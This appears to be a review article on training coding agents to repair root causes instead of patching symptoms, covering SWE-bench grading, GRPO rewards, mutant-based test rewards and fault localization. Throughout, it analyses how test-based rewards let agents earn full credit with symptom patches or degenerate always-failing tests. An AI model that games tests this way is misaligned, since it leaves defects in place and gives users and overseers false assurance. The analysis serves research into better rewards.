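# Training coding agents to fix root causes rather than patch symptoms

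## What it means to fix the cause of a bug

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can search a software project, edit its files and run its tests. People mostly give it tasks in a few sentences of plain language, and bug fixes are among the most common. The companies and researchers who build these agents train and rank them largely by whether the project's tests pass after the agent's change. A change can pass the tests by correcting the mistake in the code, which programmers call a root-cause fix. But the tests can also pass when the change only hides the problem where somebody noticed it and leaves the mistake in place, which is called a symptom patch.

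The distinction is older than AI, and it matters because a mistake left in the code can cause trouble again by another route. The mistake is then harder to find, because the crash that pointed to it is gone. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that a patch that silences a crash but breaks a small part of the feature is worse than no patch at all, because it gives the people who rely on the software false assurance.

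### From defect to failure

Andreas Zeller, a computer scientist known for his work on debugging, describes a bug as a chain of defect, infection and failure. A *defect* is incorrect code written by a programmer. When the program runs that code, some of the values in memory may become wrong, which Zeller calls an *infection*. Later code computes more wrong values from these, until the program visibly departs from correct behaviour in a way a user or a test can detect, which is the *failure*.

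*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026), which Zeller co-wrote, illustrates the chain with a small program that evaluates arithmetic. Its subtraction code contains a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so it evaluates 2 − 3 as 5. The defect is the plus sign, the infection is the 5 in memory, and the failure occurs when a test compares the 5 with the expected −1. If the same subtraction is part of a longer calculation, 4 × (2 − 3), the multiplication code receives the 5 and returns 20. Someone who looks only at the last step before the wrong answer will see the multiplication code, which is correct.

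The chain can also break before it reaches a visible failure. Calculating 2 − 0 runs the defective line but still gives 2, so it causes no infection. Calculating 0 × (2 − 3) does cause an infection, but multiplying by zero removes it before anyone sees it. A test suite can therefore run a defective line many times and pass every time, which is one reason a passing suite is weaker evidence than it looks.

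Debugging means following the chain backwards, which can show a programmer both where the fault is and why the program fails. *Fault localization* means finding the files, functions or lines responsible for a failure, and a common statistical method ranks lines by how closely their execution correlates with failing tests. A *diagnosis* explains why the program fails. Smytzek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that should return the middle one of three values, x, y and z. The ranking correctly puts a line that returns y at the top, but a passing test runs that line too. In the failing run, y is smaller than x when the program reaches the line, whereas in the passing run the two are equal, so returning y gives the right result. A programmer who has only the line number still has to work out this difference.

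Even a good account of how failing runs differ from passing ones may describe a consequence of the defect rather than its origin. To show that something causes a failure, one has to change it and see whether the failure goes away. This test can't identify a root-cause fix on its own, because symptom patches also make failures go away.

### A crash in PHP

The programming language PHP has a built-in function, range(), that produces a list of evenly spaced values. For example, range(0, 12) gives the whole numbers from 0 to 12, and range('a', 'i') gives the letters from a to i. Quotation marks show that a value is a string, meaning text. One bound can also be a number and the other a string. According to the PHP manual's entry for *range*, the function produces characters only when both bounds are strings, and numbers otherwise. The call range(9.9, '0') is therefore valid, and PHP should convert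 the string to the number 0 and count down by ones from 9.9 to 0.9.

In early versions of PHP 8.3, calling range(9.9, '0') caused a segmentation fault, meaning the operating system stopped the program for accessing memory it wasn't allowed to use. PHP's maintainers recorded the bug as GH-13094. Le and colleagues use it as an example but give the call as range(9.9, []), with an empty array as the second bound. This is probably a mistake, because range() has rejected arrays with an error since version 8.3.0.

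The defect lies in how range() decides between numbers and characters. PHP tags every value with a number for its type: 4 for an integer, 5 for a float (a number such as 9.9), 6 for a string and 7 for an array. A digit in quotation marks is awkward, because it can serve as a number or as a character. In the proposal to rework the function, PHP's developers had listed this among the problems: a string such as "1" in one bound used to make range() read both bounds as numbers. The reworked code keeps the matter open by giving a digit string the tag 7, borrowed from arrays, until it has looked at the other bound. Then, if at least one tag is 6 or higher, it applies this condition:

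`start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING`

A string's tag is 6. If the two tags add up to less than 12, the function takes the branch for numbers. Otherwise it treats both bounds as text. The reasoning must have been that two strings always add up to 12, so a smaller sum means at least one bound isn't a string. This is true for most calls.

| Call | Tags | Sum | Branch taken | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
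| range('a', 'f') | 6 + 6 | 12 | characters | yes |
| range(9, '0') | 4 + 7 | 11 | numbers | yes |
| range(9.9, 'a') | 5 + 6 | 11 | numbers | yes |
| range(9.9, '0') | 5 + 7 | 12 | characters | no |

A float and a digit string also add up to 12, so the function treats them as two strings. It then tries to read the first character of each bound. For a string, PHP stores the memory address where the text begins, but for 9.9 it stores the number itself in the same slot. The function treats the bits of 9.9 as an address, tries to read from there, and crashes. In Zeller's terms, the defect is the sum, the infection is a float in the branch meant for text, and the failure is the crash a few lines later.

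Le and colleagues compare two patches for this bug. The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check for whether either bound is not a string, which sends mixed calls to the branch for numbers. The alternative, a defensive patch, keeps the sum but raises a ValueError just before the dangerous read if either bound is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the tests that PHP had before the fix.

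The two patches give different results for range(9.9, '0'). With the maintainers' patch, the call returns its list of numbers, and the test they added with the fix compares that list with the exact expected values. With the defensive patch, the call ends in an error, so it would still not work for the person who reported the crash. A check that looks only for crashes cannot detect this problem. Le and colleagues' own crash check counts a failure only when the original crash recurs, so a patch that produces an ordinary error message passes.

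The defensive patch prevents the dangerous read for every possible input, which may be what a security team under pressure wants most. Raising an error would also have been the right outcome if PHP's rule had been that mixed bounds are an error. It is wrong here because PHP's developers did not intend mixed bounds to be an error. An agent can't learn this from the faulty code and has to gather it from the manual, from other tests or from the way people use the function.

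As a working definition, the *root cause* of a failure is the defect in the code that produces the failure and whose repair removes both the failure and its variants. Some researchers doubt that many bugs have only one root cause. A *symptom patch* stops the reported failure from showing but leaves that defect in place. The variants of GH-13094 include range('0', 9.9) and range(1.5, '7'). The defensive patch stops the crash in these too, so the definitions distinguish it from a root-cause fix only if "failure" means any departure from the intended behaviour, whether or not the code crashes.

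### How an agent works and how SWE-bench grades it

An agent usually starts with a description of the bug, often an issue that a user filed on GitHub, and a copy of the project from before the fix. For crashes and security holes, it may also get a *proof-of-concept input*, an input that triggers the problem. A harness, which is ordinary software around the language model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model might search for a function name, open a file, write a short script to reproduce the problem, change some lines and run the tests. It continues until it signals that it has finished or its budget runs out, which in the experiments of Le and colleagues meant half an hour or 500 turns. The full record of searches, commands, edits and results is the agent's *trajectory*.

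SWE-agent, one of the five systems that Smytzek and colleagues study, gives the model special commands for viewing, searching and editing code. Its successor mini-SWE-agent, from the same developers, gives the model only the ordinary command line. A third system, Agentless, follows a set procedure rather than exploring freely. It narrows the project down from files to functions to lines, generates several candidate patches for those lines, and picks one by running tests and taking a majority vote. All of these systems start from an issue, which is a user's description of a symptom and may contain no clue to the cause. The agent therefore starts at the failure, the last link in Zeller's chain, and spends much of its effort working out what happened before it.

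SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, has done more than any other benchmark to define success for such agents. It contains 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects. Later work often uses either SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that software developers screened for fairness. Each task is based on a real issue that a user reported and the change that the maintainers merged to resolve it, which also added or altered tests. The maintainers' code change is called the *reference patch*. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change, but not the reference patch or the new tests.

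After the agent submits its patch, the grading program applies it to the old code, adds the maintainers' new versions of the test files, and runs two sets of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, so passing them is evidence that the issue is gone. The other tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check for damage to the rest of the program. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes. Nobody reads the agent's patch, and it need not resemble the maintainers' fix.

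This is a stricter check than the one the defensive PHP patch passed. Many benchmarks for security bugs check only that the known input no longer causes a crash and, sometimes, that the project's older tests still pass. SWE-bench takes its fail-to-pass tests from the maintainers' own fix, and Le and colleagues call such a test a *developer's test*. Under SWE-bench's rules, the test for GH-13094 would have been a fail-to-pass test, and the defensive patch would have failed it. But maintainers write tests to confirm their own fix and to keep the bug from coming back, and they have no reason to foresee every wrong patch someone else might submit. If their test had checked only that the call no longer crashed, both patches would have counted as resolved. Researchers call a patch that passes the available tests a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct.

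### How training uses the result

The same pass-or-fail result can also be used to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward for software tasks, which is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not. This *test reward* is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it reduces a trajectory of perhaps forty steps to a single bit.

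A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, deals with this by having the model attempt each task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + ε)

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one attempt in four passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The passing attempt gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the steps of the passing attempt more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers, with a limit on how far one update can move the model.

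| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 |

A passing attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts at the same task pass. When all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the model then learns nothing from the task, even if some attempts debugged the problem far better than others.

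Suppose a training task is built on GH-13094, with the crashing call and PHP's older test suite as its tests. Of four attempts, one replaces the faulty sum as the maintainers did, one adds the defensive check, and two fail to stop the crash. The first two pass the tests, so they earn the same reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The repair and the symptom patch each get an advantage of 1, and training encourages both. If instead three attempts add the defensive check and one makes the repair, all four pass and get an advantage of zero, so the update does nothing to shift the model's habit of writing the defensive check.

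If the developer's test is added to this imaginary task, the three defensive patches fail. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and only the repair receives an advantage of 1.73. Without the test, the model would learn nothing from this task; with it, training favours the root-cause fix. PHP's maintainers wrote the test for this bug, but for many other bugs someone would have to write one, which requires knowing the correct behaviour.

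### Four views

Researchers have responded to this problem with four lines of work. Some strengthen the tests until symptom patches fail them. Others train agents to find the faulty code, or reward them for diagnosing a failure as well as for ending it. A fourth group questions the goal because many bugs, in their view, have no single root cause. Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can address: how often patches that pass are wrong, whether training on test results makes symptom patches more common, whether information about a fault's location or cause helps agents repair more bugs, and whether any grader can reliably recognise a root-cause fix.

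## The view that better tests are enough

A symptom patch passes because no test covers the behaviour next to the reported bug. Both patches for GH-13094 passed PHP's older tests, but only one passed the single test that the maintainers added with their fix. On this view, there is nothing wrong with rewarding agents for passing tests. If training favours bad patches, somebody should write the missing tests, and the same reward will then favour root-cause fixes.

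Weaknesses in the alternatives also support this view. A grader that doesn't run the code has to judge a patch by reading it, and a wrong patch can look correct. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, concludes that rewards based on running code are the most dependable, and that rewards based on similarity or preference work best as supplements. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an agent audit its own patches. They instructed it to assume that its patch was wrong and to reject any fix that swallowed an exception or handled only the reported input. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With audits and about four attempts per issue, the agent resolved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, slightly less than the 37.8% it resolved with one attempt and no audit. The agent was the only judge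 of its own work, although it could run tests during the audits.

### Rewarding the agent for its tests

Mohsin and colleagues train the agent to write tests that wrong patches fail. In their main experiments, an open model with 30 billion parameters makes six attempts at each training issue, writing a patch and a test each time. The test contains *assertions*, statements such as "2 − 3 gives −1" that end the test in failure if they are false. The agent never sees the maintainers' tests.

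The harness then makes about eight *mutants* of the patch, which are altered versions of the program. Fixed rules produce some of them, for instance by shifting a boundary or changing a value, and a separate language model writes others that look plausible but behave differently. The harness runs the maintainers' tests on the mutants and on the patches from the other five attempts, and keeps those that fail as known wrong patches. It then runs the agent's test on each of these. A wrong patch counts as caught only if an assertion fails. A crash doesn't count, since a broken test can crash on any program. If the test misses any mutants, the agent sees them and can revise its patch or its test, for up to three rounds and with a small reward penalty.

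The finished attempt receives this reward:

reward = 3.0 × correct + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

- *Correct* is the ordinary test reward, 1 or 0, from the maintainers' tests.
- *Verification* is the share of the known wrong patches that the agent's test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches all of them. The agent loses 0.5 if its test accepts its own patch when the patch is wrong, and 0.25 if its test rejects its own patch when the patch is right. The result lies between −0.5 and 1.5.
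- *Edit* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on where the agent made its change. A plausible place scores well, and so does a place that the other attempts did not try.
- *Process* runs from 0 to 1 and rewards reproducing the bug before editing.

The last two terms count only if the patch is correct or the verification score is above zero. Without this condition, an agent could earn reward for editing a likely file even if the edit achieved nothing. The location of the edit contributes at most 0.4 of a possible 5.1, so the agent has to learn where faults lie mostly from which patches work.

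A correct patch always earns more than an incorrect one, even if the agent writes a clever test for the incorrect patch. A correct patch can lose at most 0.25, for a test that rejects it, so its reward is at least 3.0 − 0.25 = 2.75. An incorrect patch can earn at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1.

Take again the small calculator whose subtraction code contains a plus sign. Suppose the agent changes the plus to a minus and writes a test with two assertions, that 2 − 3 gives −1 and that 2 − 0 gives 2. Suppose also that there are three known wrong patches, all of them mutants:

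| Mutant | 2 − 3 | 2 − 0 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts in the wrong order | 1 | −2 | yes, by both assertions |
| Drops the minus sign from the result | 1 | 2 | yes, by the first assertion |
| Returns −1 for 2 − 3, adds in all other cases | −1 | 2 | no |

The surviving mutant is a symptom patch. The test catches two of the three mutants, so its verification score is 0.67. With full marks for edit and process, the reward is 3.0 + 0.67 + 0.6 = 4.27. If the agent adds an assertion that 7 − 4 gives 3, the surviving mutant returns 11 and fails, which raises the verification score to 1.5 and the reward to 5.10.

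When an attempt succeeds, each assertion that caught a mutant also earns extra credit. Assertions that catch the same mutant share the credit for it, so the agent gains little by adding assertions that repeat one another. Suppose there are two equally weighted mutants, and one assertion catches both while another catches only the first. The assertion that catches both gets three quarters of the credit, half for the second mutant and a quarter for its share of the first.

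The weights can still reward a useless test. If the agent fixes the calculator but writes a test that fails on every program, the test catches all three mutants, earns the bonus and loses 0.25 for rejecting a correct patch. Its verification score is 1.25, nearly twice the 0.67 of the reasonable test above. Mohsin and colleagues write that the penalty prevents always-failing tests from looking useful, but by this arithmetic it is too small to guarantee that. The trained agent did not move toward such tests. The share of correct alternative patches that its tests accepted rose from 60% to 78% during reinforcement learning, and reached 84% in a variant that also penalized individual assertions for rejecting correct patches.

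### What the training achieved

Mohsin and colleagues took training data from 230 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 270 for evaluation. They first trained the model to imitate 5,061 recorded trajectories, with more weight on those that had succeeded, explored several places or finished quickly. This is supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the new reward came second. They also ran it with simpler rewards from the same starting point:

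| Training | Issues resolved at the first attempt | Share of accepted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on correctness alone | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| With the verification score added | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| With credit for individual assertions as well | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 7.8 points, of which 4.4 came from the ordinary test reward and 3.4, or nine issues out of 270, came from rewarding the agent's own tests. That second reward had a larger effect on the tests, although most of the patches they accepted were still wrong. The share of wrong patches among those accepted depends on how many are in the comparison set. Better tests also helped without better patches, raising the rate from 31.9% to 36.5% when the trained model's tests judged the untrained model's patches.

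Of the changes tested to see where the gain came from, removing the mutants and rewarding only consistency between the agent's patch and its own test lowered the result most, from 43.0% to 38.1%. That is only four issues worse than giving no reward for tests, and the difference may be chance. But it fits the argument that an agent has little reason to write a demanding test if it never has to tell a wrong patch from a right one. The result fell to 39.6% when crashes counted as catches, to 40.0% without the revision rounds, and to 41.1% without the gate on the edit and process terms.

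The trained agent's tests rejected 91% of mutants made by rules used in training, 84% of those made by rules held back from training, and 79% of those written by a language model that had played no part in training. They were weakest against the patches that matter most, the wrong ones that other systems had written as real attempts at a repair. They rejected 74% of these, so about one in four got through. What the agent learned from mutants still carried over partly to these ordinary mistakes, since the same model had rejected 51% of them before any training and 62% before reinforcement learning.

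These results come from a model that is fairly weak by current standards. Reinforcement learning raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 15.7% to 20.2%, but the model resolved none of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another benchmark. Two smaller models from an earlier family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, also improved. The results don't show how much a far stronger model, which already writes better tests, would gain.

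### Running a test with and without the patch

A test that passes after a patch proves little if it would have passed before. Mohsin and colleagues check for this with *differential verification*, which they use while an agent is working rather than in training. The agent writes a script that reproduces the bug. The harness runs the script on the patched code, then removes the patch and runs it again.

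If the script fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch scores 1.0. It scores 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the script runs the lines that the patch changed. A patch scores 0.3 if the run without it gives no usable result. If the script passes both times, it never exercised the fault, so the patch scores 0 and the search abandons that place in the code. A score of 1.0 or more ends the search. The search does not use the maintainers' tests.

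This search tried up to eight combinations of place and approach per issue and resolved 264 of the 500 issues. Eight ordinary attempts per issue resolved 234 and took about twice as many steps. When the search skipped the second run, which uses the code with the patch removed, it resolved only 237, so that run accounts for most of the gain over ordinary attempts.

The check filters out tests that miss the bug, but not patches that hide it. A script that calls range(9.9, '0') and tests only for a crash would fail on the original PHP code and pass with the defensive patch, and the search would stop there. As Mohsin and colleagues point out, the comparison shows that the patch changed what the script measures, not that the patch is correct.

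### Giving the hard tests more weight

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a project's existing tests but changes how much each one counts. The usual reward gives a patch that fails one test in a hundred the same score as a patch that fails them all. When Xu and colleagues instead rewarded the share of tests that pass, the model's performance collapsed early in training. Most of a project's tests cover old features and pass before the agent has done anything, so changing very little is a safe way to score well. Under this reward, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.7 times the average reward for making progress.

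Their method, CodeLift, compares the attempts at a task with one another. Tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches form one group, and so do patches with identical results. The weight of a group of tests depends on how many groups of patches fail it:

weight = share of patch groups that fail these tests ÷ sum of these shares over all test groups

Suppose a task has ten tests and the agent makes four attempts, A to D. All four pass the seven old tests. A and B also pass the two tests for the reported failure, and only A passes the test for a neighbouring input. C and D fail the same three tests, so the patches form three groups: A, B, and C with D. No group fails the old tests, one fails the two tests for the reported failure, and two fail the test for the neighbouring input, so the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3 respectively.

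| Attempt | Tests passed | Usual reward | Share of tests | CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a repair | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B, a symptom patch | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| C and D, no progress | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.00 |

The harness recalculates the weights throughout training, so a test stops counting once every attempt passes it, and harder tests count for more. CodeLift also scores the code as it stood each time the agent ran tests, so useful early steps can earn credit even if the agent later spoils the patch.

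With CodeLift, another 30-billion-parameter model reached 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% with the usual reward. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it reached 20.2%, compared with 16.5%. Without the scores for intermediate steps, CodeLift reached 35.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 19.9% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

CodeLift makes good use of a demanding test but cannot supply one. If nobody had written the test for the neighbouring input, A and B would both score 1. Where the test does exist, B earns 0.33 instead of the 0 it would get under the usual reward, so CodeLift is more lenient towards this symptom patch. This leniency is a drawback of giving partial credit, which makes it possible to learn from tasks that no attempt solves.

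### Tests that check too little

When a user reports a bug, the maintainers usually haven't written a test for it yet, so agents write their own tests to reproduce the failure. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on these tests. For 100 issues, they replaced mini-SWE-agent's reproduction test with one from each of three specialised test generators in turn. The agent resolved 74 issues with its own tests and 71, 71 and 73 with the replacements.

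One of the failures involved Django, a Python web framework. Its administration pages displayed Chinese characters in certain fields as escape codes. The form for editing a record and the page for viewing it both had this problem, and each needed its own fix. The generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, but the viewing page still displayed escape codes.

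In response, Guo and colleagues built SWE-Doctor, an agent that first lists the separate behaviours the issue asks for and writes a test for each. It then runs these tests in a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its values, and records where the fault seems to be and how the failure spread. It writes the patch only after these steps. Averaged over five language models, SWE-Doctor resolved 75.7% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, against 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. The difference was larger on 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, 59.4% against 50.5%.

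A trial on 50 issues measured the effects of the tests and the debugger separately. SWE-Doctor resolved 56% of the issues, compared with 46% to 48% when it used tests from the other generators and 48% without the debugger. The debugger made no difference on issues where the agent's tests were sound, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed on the maintainers' fix. Where the tests failed even on the maintainers' fix, the debugger raised the rate from 40.6% to 53.1%. These differences amount to only a few issues, but they suggest that better tests are enough only when the agent manages to write several good ones. Otherwise, it needs some account of why the program failed.

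Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, examined the wrong patches that sound tests accept. In one example, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula. The maintainers corrected the check that failed to recognise these denominators. A wrong patch left the check alone and simplified the formula beforehand, so these denominators never reached it. A test that only required the output to differ from the known bad output accepted both patches, while one that required the exact expected output accepted only the maintainers' fix. Tan and colleagues call the first kind of test *lax* and the second *rigorous*, and they call a test *misaligned* if it rejects the maintainers' fix.

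To sort tests on a larger scale, they had a language model write 280 mutants of each reference patch, following five recipes. One recipe is symptom suppression, for instance catching the exception that the test looks for or silencing a warning. A sound test counts as lax if about a fifth or more of all the mutants pass it but fail the maintainers' test. The researchers then gave tests of each kind to an agent running GPT-5-mini and compared its results with and without them:

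| Kind of test | Resolved without the test | Resolved with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The comparison is partly circular. Tan and colleagues define a rigorous test as one that agrees with the maintainers' test, then use the maintainers' test to judge whether the agent has resolved the issue. A rigorous test may help partly because it shows the agent what it will be graded on. The result for lax tests is harder to dismiss, because those tests also reproduce the bug but did not help the agent.

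They also found that when an agent wrote a patch and a test together, both were wrong on 19.9% of issues, compared with the 10.6% expected if the mistakes were independent. An agent that misreads the issue builds the same misreading into both, so the faulty patch passes the faulty test.

Their system, CoHarden, therefore has the agent write a first test before changing the code. In each of up to five rounds, the agent writes a patch and a new version of the test, and a language model makes about twelve mutants of the patch. If too many mutants that failed the previous test pass the new one, the test has become laxer, so CoHarden goes back to the first test and shows the agent which mutants got through. On 433 issues, CoHarden raised the rate for GPT-5-mini from 61.4% to 69.4%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.8% to 78.7%. When GPT-5-mini wrote the early test but had no hardening rounds, its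 rate was 61.0%. The cost for that model rose from 56 to 84 cents per issue.

Using different agents to write the tests and the patch is another way to keep the same misreading out of both. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a separate test-writing agent whose training reward depends partly on how well its tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. After training, 62.2% of its tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch, about 25 percentage points below the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

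### Stronger tests during training

CoHarden improves tests while an agent works on a bug. Two experiments from late 2026 gave different results on whether stronger tests also improve training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, checked 17,861 training tasks by having a language model write plausible wrong patches and running the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, a wrong patch earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these, then trained the same model on identical tasks with the old and new tests separately. It scored 59.1% on held-out issues after 200 updates with the new tests, but never rose above 55.5% in 350 updates with the old ones.

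Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, added 493 tests to a set of 512 training tasks, enough to catch about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. They trained a model three times with the added tests and three times without, and found no detectable difference in scores on held-out issues. The model trained with the added tests also did about as badly on those tests as the model trained without them, so weak tests in the benchmark can't fully explain the result.

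The two groups looked for different kinds of wrong patch, which may account for the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it changed behavior that the original code and the reference patch share. Their new tests therefore detect patches that break a working feature, but not patches that merely leave part of the defect in place, because those still behave like the original code where the defect remains. Liu and colleagues used wrong patches that did not fix the issue, which is closer to symptom patching. Their result is therefore more relevant, but it rests on single training runs, and nobody has yet repeated it with tests aimed specifically at symptom patches.

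Tests can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues got a clear improvement of 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, mainly by replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. Such a test might call an internal function that the issue never mentions. Making tests stricter can easily produce more tests that reject correct fixes. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tests written by twelve agents on a large collection of right and wrong patches. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall record, but its tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks.

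Practice at writing tests seems to help models repair code. When Lu and colleagues added recorded examples of test writing to a model's training, its score rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Some of this gain may come just from having more training data. With equal amounts of data, choosing examples whose tests separated right patches from wrong ones added less than one point on each of three benchmarks, compared with choosing examples whose tests only reproduced the bug.

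### Who decides what is correct

The main objection to relying on tests is that a test checks a program only on the inputs that somebody chose. Requiring tests to catch mutants raises the standard for those inputs, but somebody still has to choose them. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for the share of mutants a test could still miss after catching all M that were randomly drawn. With 95% confidence, that share is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/M). This is 4.6% for 64 mutants, 8.9% for 32, and 31% for the eight that the harness draws per patch in training. The formula holds only for further mutants of the same kind, and the fall from 91% to 74% shows that real agents also make other kinds of mistakes.

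A second difficulty is that the reward counts a patch as "correct" if it passes the maintainers' tests. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure agreement with those tests. If PHP's maintainers had tested only for the crash, the defensive patch would earn the full 3.0. An agent that submitted it with a better test, one that required the list of numbers, would lose 0.25 because the "correct" patch failed its test. Training would therefore discourage the test that exposes the symptom patch. The method can bring an agent's tests closer to the maintainers' standard, but it doesn't reward the agent for exceeding that standard.

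Defenders of tests can reasonably reply that a gap in a test suite is specific enough for somebody to find and close, and that the new test then checks every later patch. Mohsin and colleagues treat their weakest result this way, as a reason to train on a wider range of wrong patches. A grader that reads patches doesn't avoid the problem either, because it also has to work out what the program should do.

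The reply works best where a source states the intended behaviour, as PHP's manual does for range(), but often no source does. Lu and colleagues describe an issue in Caddy, a web server, where a setting for network addresses failed when it contained more than one address. The official tests require the addresses in a particular order. A test written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted any order but required an error when the setting was empty. The issue mentions neither requirement, so a developer has to decide what Caddy should do before anyone can write a better test.

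## The view that agents should be trained to find the faulty code

Tests judge a patch after the agent has written it. By then the agent has already chosen which lines to change, and a second line of research treats that choice as a skill with its own training data, reward and score. An agent that edits code downstream of the defect can at best hide the failure, because the defective line still runs and still produces a wrong value. (Some bugs have more than one good place for a repair, which weakens this argument for them.)

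Location is also easy to check. The reference patch shows which files, functions and lines the maintainers changed, and a short program can compare these with an agent's answer without installing the project or running a test. The comparison can also distinguish between attempts that get the same test reward. When every attempt at a task fails the tests, a location reward can still be higher for one that at least found the right file.

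In unfamiliar code, agents seem to struggle most with finding the fault. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a tool that changes how a project looks to an agent without changing what the code does. On the altered projects, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that agents resolved fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. Agents also took more steps, and about 82% to 84% of the extra steps went into exploring and locating code rather than editing or testing it. Scores on well-known projects may therefore overstate how well agents find faults elsewhere.

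### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

Fault localization is older than language models. Earlier repair programs began with a ranked list of suspicious lines, and *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) describes this first step as one that seriously affects their results. The list usually came from *spectrum-based localization*, which needs only a record of which tests ran which lines and which tests failed. A line is more suspicious if failing tests run it often and passing tests run it rarely. *FDG* (2021) gives one of the most widely studied formulas, the Ochiai score:

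score = ef ÷ √((ef + nf) × (ef + ep))

- *ef* is the number of failing tests that run the line.
- *nf* is the number of failing tests that do not run it.
- *ep* is the number of passing tests that run it.

The score lies between 0 and 1. Passing tests that never run the line do not affect it.

Suppose a program reads dates from a file, and a faulty line in its parser swaps the day and the month. Five tests use 1 January, 2 February and so on up to 5 May, and they pass because the swap makes no difference. A sixth test uses 25 December. The parser returns month 25, an error handler later in the program rejects it, and the test fails.

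| Line | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty line in the parser | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Error handler | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Line that prints a valid date | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.00 |

The error handler gets the highest possible score, although its code is correct. The faulty line gets 1 ÷ √(1 × 6), or 0.41, because the five passing tests run it too. An agent that follows this ranking will open the error handler first, where the easiest way to make the test pass is a symptom patch that stops rejecting the date.

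Adding passing tests cannot put the parser ahead of the handler. Every test that reaches the handler has already run the parser, so the handler's *ep* can never exceed the parser's, and as long as the same failing tests run both, the handler scores at least as high. Adding a failing test that runs the parser but not the handler does help. For example, the program reads 3 April as 4 March, a valid date, so a test of that date fails without reaching the handler. Adding this test raises the parser's score to 0.53 and lowers the handler's to 0.71. A second test of the same kind brings the parser to 0.61 and the handler to 0.58, which puts the parser first.

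The formula can therefore find the defect only after somebody has written tests for its variants. In *SBEST* (2024), a study of localization from crash reports, only 3.33% of the bugs had a test that triggered the fault. An agent can write a test from the report, but with only one failing test, the formula ranks the error handler above the defect.

### Searching with a language model

*Inquest* (2026) describes a family of older tools that work without a failing test. They rank files by how closely their text resembles the bug report, and add votes from similar past reports. These tools have a similar weakness, because users describe what they saw. A report about the date program would probably quote the error message, and those words are in the error handler.

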